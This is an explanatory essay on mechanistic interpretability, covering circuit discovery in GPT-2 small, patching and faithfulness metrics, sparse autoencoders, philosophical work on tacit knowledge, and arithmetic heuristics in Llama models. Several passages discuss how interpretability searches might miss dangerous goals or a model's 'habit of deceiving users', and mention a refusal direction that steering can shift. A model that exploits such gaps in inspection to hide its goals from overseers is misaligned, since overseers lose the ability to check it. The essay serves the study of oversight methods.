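# What the search for rule-like circuits in language models can miss

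## How researchers search for circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of the work concerns language models, which take text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but they do not write the procedure the trained model uses to predict the next token. That procedure is encoded in millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can work it out just by reading them.

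*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The result is often a *circuit*, a small set of the model's components and connections that the researchers say produces a given behaviour. Some circuits are rule-like, meaning that their parts have stable roles and together carry out a procedure one could write down in a few steps. The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how a small model decides which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

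### The transformer as a graph

Today's main language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer the components read the current vectors, compute something from them and add the result back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer k as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors):

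h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the stream after layer k, and h₀ is the stream before the first layer, when it holds only the tokens and their positions. Attn and MLP are the two kinds of processing in a layer. The final stream equals h₀ plus everything the components in all layers have added. The model then converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

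The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones to produce weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, which it adds to the stream. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head "attends to" that token. The *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early circuit work, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, for a total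 of 144 heads and twelve MLP blocks.

Because all components add to the same stream, each component's input includes the output of every earlier one. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,000 edges when a head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges.

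Researchers choose nodes partly for convenience. Engineers specified the heads and MLP blocks, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a trained network need not divide its work the same way. A single head can take part in several unrelated tasks.

### Ablation, patching and attribution scores

To learn whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers interfere with the component and watch the model's output. The simplest method is *ablation*, which replaces the component's activity with something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros, the component's average activity over a set of prompts, or its activity on a different prompt. Zeros are an arbitrary choice, and later components may depend on the usual average level of what they receive, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. Using averages disrupts the model less, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders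 (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keeps whatever is constant. If all the prompts are English sentences about two people, the processing of ordinary English grammar stays in place, which is useful for isolating one narrow task.

*Activation patching* is the more targeted tool. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of three runs. In the first, the clean run, the model processes the original prompt while the researcher records every component's activity. In the second, the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that lacks the information relevant to the behaviour. The third repeats one of the first two, but with a single component's activity taken from the other. Putting corrupted activity into the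 clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer, while putting clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. A researcher can also patch a single edge, so that only one later component receives the swapped activity and the others receive the original.

Exact patching is slow, since it needs a separate run for every node or edge, and a large model has a great many edges. *Attribution patching* replaces the experiment with an estimate. Write a for a component's activity and m for the measure of the model's output. The estimated effect of patching the component is then

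(a on the corrupted prompt − a on the clean prompt) · (gradient of m with respect to a)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as a changes, so the product, called an *attribution score*, is how far m would move if that rate stayed constant. One calculation gives the gradients for all components. The score is accurate when the output responds linearly to the component, but it can be badly wrong when the response is nonlinear. A common refinement therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

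Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in their benchmark, *MIB*, on four tasks with models of up to eight billion parameters. The refined estimate did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching of edges did not always do best where it was feasible to run. This may be partly because the researchers could only run it on fewer examples. They also mention that exact patching, like the estimates, has a deeper limitation. It scores each edge separately, and removing many edges together may not have the effect that the separate scores suggest.

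### The search in order

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the workflow that several research groups had been following by hand, and automated part of it. The workflow has changed little since. The study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues shows each stage in its original, manual form.

The researchers first choose a behaviour. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. A three-step rule is enough to get this right:

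1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Next, researchers need a set of prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a measure of success. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Each corrupted version kept the template but used three unrelated names, so no name repeated and there was no longer one plausible recipient. They measured success by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

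Researchers then score the connections. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct connection from each head to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. To find which earlier heads influenced those few, they patched the connections between them, and they repeated this step until they reached the early layers. In the automated version, a program computes an attribution score for every edge on every prompt and averages the scores over the dataset. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes this as the common practice.

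The researchers keep the top-scoring parts and drop the rest. Wang and colleagues ended up with 26 of the 144 heads. An automated search usually keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally 80% or more, on a measure called *faithfulness*. This is a score for how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues define it in the same way:

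f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

In this formula, m is the measure of success, here the average logit difference. G is the full model, C is the circuit, run with all other parts ablated, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. The denominator is the performance to be explained, and the numerator is how much of it the circuit recovers. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the empty model 0.5. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would give 0.83, because it would count the 0.5 that the model scores even with every part ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty model. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and falls below 0 if it does worse than the empty model.

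Wang and colleagues used the simpler comparison. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. This proportion equals f if the empty model scores zero. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later measured 3.484 for the model and 3.119 for the circuit on prompts of the same kind, or 89.5%. The two results agree well, although such scores depend a good deal on the ablation method.

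The last stage is to name the roles. In a manual search this goes on alongside the scoring, while an automated search leaves it until the end. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes. Three of them carry the main line of the rule:

- *Duplicate token heads* are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
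- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) are active at the end of the prompt. They pick up that signal and change the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to "John".
- *Name mover heads*, also active at the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for these labels goes beyond the patching results. To check the name movers, for instance, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it put all its attention on a given name. The three name movers put that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

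Two of the remaining classes, previous token heads and induction heads, work in pairs and detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name mover heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and the authors speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. When the authors ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added eight of these, called backup name mover heads, to the circuit.

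### Directions, steering and sparse autoencoders

Circuits can also have smaller nodes than heads and MLP blocks. These can be single neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with *directions*, which are fixed vectors in the space of a model's activations. The idea is that a property such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one direction, and that activity along it measures how strongly the property is present. A property that a model represents, usually by one direction, is called a *feature*. One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations on prompts that have the property and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. Researchers can then test the direction by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of it to the stream during a run. Researchers have found a direction of this kind that makes a model more or less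 likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

A *sparse autoencoder* searches for directions that researchers haven't specified in advance. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each of the language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction, each α is its strength on the current input, and nearly all the α are zero. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the vector has dimensions. This fits a popular hypothesis, called superposition, that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Researchers name each direction by looking at the text on which it is active, and some then use the directions as the nodes of a circuit, though the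 sum never exactly matches the original activation vector.

### A possible bias in the search

Bayat Makou and colleagues list circuits that researchers have found for copying earlier text, comparing numbers, producing the next item in a series, answering questions from a passage and other tasks. Conmy and colleagues used their automated method to find how GPT-2 small chooses a year later than a given one. The method kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

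Both successes, however, began with a behaviour that researchers chose because it looked explainable. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and Conmy and colleagues note that researchers most often choose a clearly defined behaviour, since a vague one would yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. This is a sensible way to start a science, but it makes the known circuits a poor sample of what models contain.

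Even in this favourable case, the written rule describes only part of the model's behaviour. Nainani and colleagues added a few words to the prompt ("Mary was happy") so that both names occur twice. A model following the rule would discard both names and have none left to output, but GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher about 89% of the time.

Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP blocks out of their circuit, though these blocks may also help choose the name. The model still did the task well when they ablated any single block except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later blocks together. This is weak evidence that the later blocks help choose the name, because removing eleven of twelve blocks damages the model in many ways. But we would expect the same results if the blocks shared that work, and a search that scores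 parts one at a time would have trouble distinguishing this from a case where they play no part in it.

If a model contains a mechanism for some behaviour, the chance that a search finds it and describes it correctly may depend on how compact and rule-like the mechanism is. If so, the search will probably miss or misdescribe content that is spread thinly over many components, and content that exists only as a *tendency*, a shift in how likely the model is to behave in some way across many situations. Confirming more circuits cannot settle whether this happens, because the confirmed circuits never include mechanisms that the search is unable to detect.

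## Explicit rules and tacit knowledge

Philosophers were arguing about beliefs that exist only as tendencies long before anyone searched a language model for circuits. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), a review of a book by Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett retold a remark by the designer of a chess program. The designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who brings it out too soon often has to keep moving it away from attackers. The remark was useful to opponents because they could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

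An *explicit representation* is an identifiable internal state that stands for some content and that the system uses as such. A spreadsheet cell that holds a price is an example. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle*, which is the internal state itself, from the *content*, which is what the state stands for. It notes that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in a model's activations and sometimes the property of the text that the direction stands for. Content is *tacit* when the system has no separate vehicle for it but acts on it through the organisation of the system as a whole. The chess program's preference for early queen moves seems to be tacit in this sense.

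### How a program could come to favour its queen

Dennett doesn't say what inside the program produced these moves. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works through several possibilities, and someone examining the program would find quite different things in each case.

The simplest is that the program creates the goal while it runs. Suppose one of its rules is to try to deploy its highest-rated piece in a certain situation, which usually arises early, while that piece is still the queen. The code contains no rule about moving the queen early, but during the game the program's memory holds the goal "deploy the queen". Cummins finds this case boring and assumes that Dennett meant something else. Interpretability researchers would have a fair chance of finding such a goal, because they record a model's activity while it runs.

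The content can also lie in the order of the program's steps. Suppose the program considers moves by its weakest pieces first and turns to stronger ones only when it finds nothing acceptable. Suppose too that its designers had the later parts of the game in mind, so its scoring favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the weaker pieces' moves and soon turns to the queen. Cummins compares this to a repair program that checks the capacitors in a circuit only after verifying the power supply. While the repair program is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even though nothing in its memory records this.

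In another version, part of the explanation lies outside the program. Good opponents might know how to frustrate its tactics for controlling the centre of the board, until only the queen can protect its knights. Drawing out the queen is then the opponents' goal. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and a parked car to look for. Nobody could work out where the house is from the directions alone, without following them on the ground or on a map.

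Or the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and execute it without representing it. Cummins says a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch" in the same way. The program can't use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence, so he denies that the program believes it should move its queen early. He prefers to say that it has "inexplicit information".

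The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also executes a rule without representing it. As far as anyone knows, no part of the model represents the rule that a name occurring twice should be discarded, but the attention heads more or less carry out that step. So researchers can already find some tacit contents, even though these have no vehicle. The chess program whose queen comes out under pressure from opponents would be much harder to explain this way. Ablating its centre tactics might well stop the early queen moves, but it would also change most of its opening play, and a researcher who found those tactics would have little reason to connect them with the queen.

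### The regress argument

Dennett returned to the subject in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), where he argued that a system with explicit representations must also have tacit know-how. His argument descends from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a simple inference:

1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
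2. These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
3. Therefore, these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts both premises but asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a rule: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts the rule as another premise and asks why the conclusion follows from the longer list. Achilles then needs another rule, and so on without end. If applying a rule always required first consulting another rule about how to apply it, nobody could ever apply one.

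Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument about action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that acting intelligently can't always require consulting a rule first, because a person can also consult rules intelligently or stupidly, for instance by picking one that doesn't fit the situation. If consulting a rule intelligently required consulting another rule first, the same would be true of that rule, and so on without end. So a person must be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a rule.

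Dennett distinguishes tacit know-how from what is *implicit* in a system. Something is implicit if it follows logically from the system's explicit representations, as the theorems of geometry follow from its axioms. Tacit know-how enables the system to use its explicit representations at all. A language model needs it too. A user can make a rule fully explicit by writing "Answer in French" in the prompt, but if training had given the model no tendency to follow instructions, adding "Follow the instruction above" wouldn't help.

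The argument seems sound, but it shows only that some know-how must be tacit. Fodor had already answered Ryle in *The Language of Thought* (1975) by pointing to computers. A computer follows written programs, and the regress stops because engineers built the processor to carry out a small set of basic operations without further instructions. Everything above that level could be explicit, so one thin layer of tacit know-how is enough to stop the regress. The argument doesn't establish whether a model's knowledge of chess, its preference for short answers or a habit of deceiving users is tacit, or what share of the model's contents are. These are empirical questions, and the answer may differ from one content to the next.

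A transformer is more like the rubber band than like Fodor's computer, because its weights do not contain a program that some other part of the model reads. The components just perform their computations, so the natural place to look for explicit representations is in the activations that pass between them. This makes it plausible that much of what a model can do is tacit, but doesn't prove it, because an early component could still write something like a rule into the residual stream for later components to use.

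### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was giving his own views, applied Dennett's argument to language models in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Sparse autoencoders had become the field's main method, and Smith thought that much of the work relied on assumptions that few people had stated. He distinguishes three claims:

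- *Weak linear representation*: networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions.
- *Strong linear representation*: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as directions.
- *Monosemanticity*: each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without reference to the rest of the model.

Strong linear representation and monosemanticity together make up the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the model. Smith considers weak linear representation well supported. But finding more directions does little to confirm the strong version, because examples of one kind of representation do not rule out others. Researchers have found features that do not fit a single direction. The difference matters in practice because some researchers had proposed making models safe by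 listing all their features and checking each for danger.

Smith objects to the idea that each direction has one meaning, for several reasons. A direction might have a function without corresponding to anything in the text, like the variable in a computer program that counts how many times a step has run. It would be hard to work out that function just from the texts on which the direction was active. A direction's role may also depend on the circuit that uses it. In small models, he found directions that seemed to signal whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower. A catalogue of directions can also be accurate but still hide how a model works. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large sparse autoencoder could learn nine directions instead, one for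 each combination. Each would be easy to name, but the list would obscure the fact that the model combines colours with shapes.

Some researchers expected to find many more features because models could state facts for which nobody had yet found a direction. In his discussion of tacit content, Smith replies that this follows only if a model needs a direction for every fact it can state. A chess player moving a knight might picture the board and choose a move there, but that is more or less the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point the player, or the network, must be able to make the move without looking up a further representation. A collection of circuits and heuristics could do this without any direction that stands for the rule about how knights move. Similarly, a direction for Arabic text shows something about how a model represents that a text is in Arabic, but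 much less about how the model detects this.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. It combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible continuations. Suppose AlphaZero chooses move A over move B. Sometimes the network's estimates could explain why. In other cases, the program chooses A because it has searched a huge number of continuations and those that follow A came out better on average. Some variable must eventually record the choice of A, but Smith argues that no part smaller than the whole system has to represent the reasons for it.

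AlphaZero is a good example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. It keeps running scores for the moves it examines, so an observer could trace which continuations favoured A. It need not contain a compact reason, though, such as "A is better because it protects the king". Engineers wrote the search procedure and understand it completely. A catalogue of directions in the neural network would miss that procedure, but circuit research tries to describe procedures, and such a description would include it. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He uses AlphaZero to show that this kind of computation is possible.

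How much this matters depends on what researchers want from interpretability. Smith contrasts existence proofs with exhaustive guarantees. Researchers who want an example of a worrying mechanism can look for explicit representations, and finding one is enough even if other mechanisms may be tacit. But a list of a model's explicit representations can show that it has no dangerous goal only if all goals must be explicit. Smith's counterexample is that many animals behave as if they had the goal of passing on their genes, though no state inside them represents that goal. They do this through a large number of separate behaviours. Similarly, a well-tested circuit is evidence that a mechanism exists, but a failed search is evidence against a mechanism only if the search would probably have found it.

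In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and said in the title that the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks the regress argument was probably always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to say that models mainly work with directions, which people may not be able to interpret, though he is sceptical of that too. He also says that far fewer researchers hold the strong view than when he wrote the essay, and that they now value sparse autoencoders more as tools for exploration.

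The regress rules out a list of features as a complete explanation, because the list leaves out the operations that produce and use them. But calling the regress "fatal" may be too strong, since a model could still store every variable in a direction with one clear meaning and leave only the operations tacit. We would need to measure real models to find out whether they come close to this.

### Beliefs that share one set of weights

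Tacit contents might also be inseparable, with no part of a network belonging to one more than to the others. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some neural networks store information this way. They say that ordinary psychology treats beliefs as *functionally discrete*. A person can gain or lose one belief while keeping nearly all the others, and someone with two good reasons to go to the office may go because of only one of them.

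They trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether sixteen simple statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. The network stored all its answers in the same small set of weights, many of which contributed to many answers. They also trained a network on the same statements plus one more. Its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and no separate part corresponded to the added statement. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about dogs, as opposed to cats, caused a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as ordinary psychology understands them.

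If a language model stored its contents this way, a circuit search would have little to isolate. Ablating the parts that store one content would also damage many other contents, and the search might well return the same parts for all of them.

The demonstration's comparison of weights is weak evidence, because two training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even if the data are the same. The network also had only four hidden units, which left hardly any room to keep sixteen statements apart, whereas a modern language model has thousands of dimensions in each layer. The paper considers the objection that discrete states might appear in the activations of the hidden units even if they are absent from the weights. It replies that an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing an input, but a belief persists when nobody is thinking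 about it. This is a reasonable point about beliefs, but it matters less for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to know what produced an answer can use a pattern that exists only while the model produces it.

### A test for tacit knowledge

Martin Davies proposed a way to tell cases like these apart in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), which asks what it takes for a neural network to know a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's account and applies it to language models. Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. Conformity is too weak, because many rules can fit the same behaviour. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, it may be conforming to a rule about ears, a rule about pupils, or both.

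Budding's main requirement is *causal systematicity*. When several input-output pairs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the system should produce all the outputs. He illustrates this with a small network that names the city where a landmark stands. It answers "Paris" to several differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower. If the network is causally systematic, the same internal process, or *causal common factor*, handles all these questions, and another process handles questions about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. A network that had memorised each question separately could give exactly the same answers, but a researcher can tell the two apart by changing their internal parts. Changing the common factor should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, while changing one memorised link should affect the answer to only one wording of the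 question.

Davies has two other requirements. People must be able to describe the inputs and outputs as meaning something, which is easy with text. Inputs that mean the same must also share some property that causes the same mechanism to process them. Davies argued that networks with distributed representations fail the second requirement. Such a network may represent coffee differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", with no pattern common to both. Budding thinks this requirement is too strict, and that it is enough for a language model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, since similar vectors will tend to receive similar processing.

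Her reply is plausible, though she relies heavily on the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any other processing. In a typical transformer, the starting vector for "coffee" doesn't vary with the words around it, so at this stage the model has the common property that Davies wanted, at least for single words. But the later layers still have to bring two different ways of asking about the Eiffel Tower to the same mechanism, and only experiments on those layers can show whether they do.

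Budding takes her evidence from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and found that MLP blocks in the middle layers were important when a model completed factual sentences. They then altered the weights of one such block so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new answer when the question was worded differently, and its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding concludes that the block works as a kind of common factor, and that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

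She also describes the weaknesses of this evidence. Some edits did not carry over to other wordings, and some disturbed unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing those the tracing method had picked out. So a successful edit shows where researchers can change a set of answers together, but the model may not normally store the fact there. Budding adds that a common factor may extend over several layers, perhaps with some redundancy, and that tracing might then reveal only part of it.

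Even with these reservations, the test is useful because it replaces a general question about tacit content with two measurements: how many of the relevant cases change when researchers alter a mechanism, and how little else changes. In the chess program, it separates tacit content that has its own cause from tacit content that shares a cause with other behavior, though the two look identical from outside. If the program executes an instruction to deploy the queen early, deleting the instruction stops those moves and leaves the rest of its play much as it was. If the moves result from the program's general scoring of aggression, changing the scoring may stop them too, but it will also alter many moves by other pieces.

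Budding further distinguishes two senses of "tacit", according to why observers can't read a rule off the system. In the weaker sense, they need special tools to find it, so a grammatical rule that researchers locate in a network was tacit until then. In the stronger sense, the structure that guides the behaviour has no meaningful description, even in principle. She notes that this can depend on the available vocabulary, since a structure that everyday words can't describe might have a good description in technical terms. Researchers can't tell from a failed search which kind of tacit content they have missed.

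### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They reason that a network that does well on new data must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that stating a regularity is shorter than listing every case. They also connect understanding with compression, arguing that people understand something when they have a short description from which they can reproduce or predict the details. They conclude that a network that has learned real structure contains something people can understand.

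A short description may mean nothing to a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this, noting that a compressed computer file doesn't generally help anyone understand the original. They rely on a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. They may well be right, but this only gives researchers a reason to hope that it is true. The evidence for it consists mainly of the algorithms that researchers have already found, and the search favours mechanisms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a model may sometimes rely on memorised answers or on "bags of faulty heuristics".

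Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a stricter standard for explanations than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only outputs. Their standard, *explanatory faithfulness*, requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. They hold that each model has one ideal explanation against which researchers can judge their own. Williams and colleagues doubt that a complex system has a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists, for example, study cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain. On this view, a mechanism that looks like many small, scattered effects at the level of attention heads might still have a simple description at another level.

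This disagreement matters less than it might seem to what a circuit search can miss, because an explanation can be easy to understand without describing a small circuit for the behaviour. Cummins explains in a few sentences, which any chess player could follow, how a program with poor centre tactics ends up exposing its queen. His explanation mentions the tactics, the knights and the habits of good opponents, but no rule about the queen. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true of a language model even if a search for the rule behind one of its tendencies found nothing, or found a mechanism that nobody connected to the tendency.

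## When many partial heuristics do the work of a rule

The four language models studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seem to do arithmetic by combining many rough rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". A *heuristic* here detects a pattern in the numbers, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and makes answers that fit it more likely. Arithmetic looks like an ideal place to find a rule-like circuit, because a model could learn an exact procedure such as adding column by column with carries, but the researchers concluded that these models do not work this way.

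### Finding the neurons

The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The answer was always a single token, so a model had to produce all its digits at once. The four models differed a great deal in how often they got such problems right:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
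| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which makes the two weaker models look better than they are. To find the circuit, the researchers used only problems the model answered correctly.

They first patched the activations of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for addition. Three of them also serve the other operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

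A circuit study could have stopped at the description "attention heads gather the numbers and MLP blocks calculate the result", which is accurate but doesn't explain how the blocks calculate it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched individual neurons inside those blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activity h, to the residual stream, so a block's output is the sum h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … over all its neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Over sixteen layers, that is about 3,200 neurons for each operation.

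To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. For addition, this gives a grid of about 90,000 problems. Many of the grids showed clear stripes or blocks, and the researchers drew up a list of heuristic types from them:

- *Range*: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 240 to 270.
- *Remainder*: one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
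- *Digit pattern*: one of the numbers, or the result, has a certain digit in a certain place, such as a 5 in the tens.

Two rarer types cover problems with two identical numbers and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. The researchers also calculated which number tokens each neuron's vector makes more likely. Some neurons respond to a property of the result and make answers with that property more likely. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often produce output with no obvious relation to the answer, presumably for later neurons to use.

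A program then matched neurons to heuristics. If k problems fit a heuristic, the program took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and checked how many of them fit. (For neurons that raise answers directly, it took the problems on which the neuron contributed most to the right answer.) It counted a share of 60% or more as a match, and 91% of the top neurons matched at least one heuristic. A match is weaker evidence for the broadest heuristics. Half of all the problems have an even first number, so a neuron with no pattern would score about 50% on that heuristic. But only about 9% of the additions have a result between 240 and 270, so a score of 60% there is strong evidence.

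### One sum worked through

Two of the example neurons for Llama3-8B respond to 162 + 92 = 254, but neither can determine the answer alone. One, in layer 17, responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5, as both 162 and 92 do. The other, in layer 31, responds to results between 240 and 270 and to results with a 5 in the tens place. The tokens it raises most are 254, 255 and 253.

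A simplified version with invented strengths shows how a combination can. Suppose that four heuristics are active, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it:

| Candidate | 240 to 270 | 5 in the tens | Remainder 4 after division by 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 264 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 252 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
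| 154 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Many numbers fit each heuristic, but only 254 fits all four. A logit lead of 1 over the runners-up would make 254 about 2.7 times as probable as each of them. The real model has thousands of neurons whose contributions vary in size, and many of their heuristics overlap.

In the simplified version, ablating the range heuristic would leave 254 tied with 154. In the real model, the overlap between heuristics should reduce the damage, and it did when Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the ablated heuristic, and generally by less on other problems.

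A second experiment is more convincing. For each problem, the researchers identified the heuristics that should apply and ablated the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, in the finished model and at earlier stages of its training. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem.

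The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer. The comparison showed no particular step that went wrong, as there would be if someone forgot to carry a digit.

The heuristics' labels describe when a neuron is active and which answers it makes more likely, but not how the model computes the neuron's input. A neuron that responds to results between 240 and 270 needs an input that already contains some information about the result. A rough total of the two numbers is enough for a range, but a neuron that responds to the result's last digit needs an input that somehow combines the last digits of both numbers.

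### A network that follows one rule

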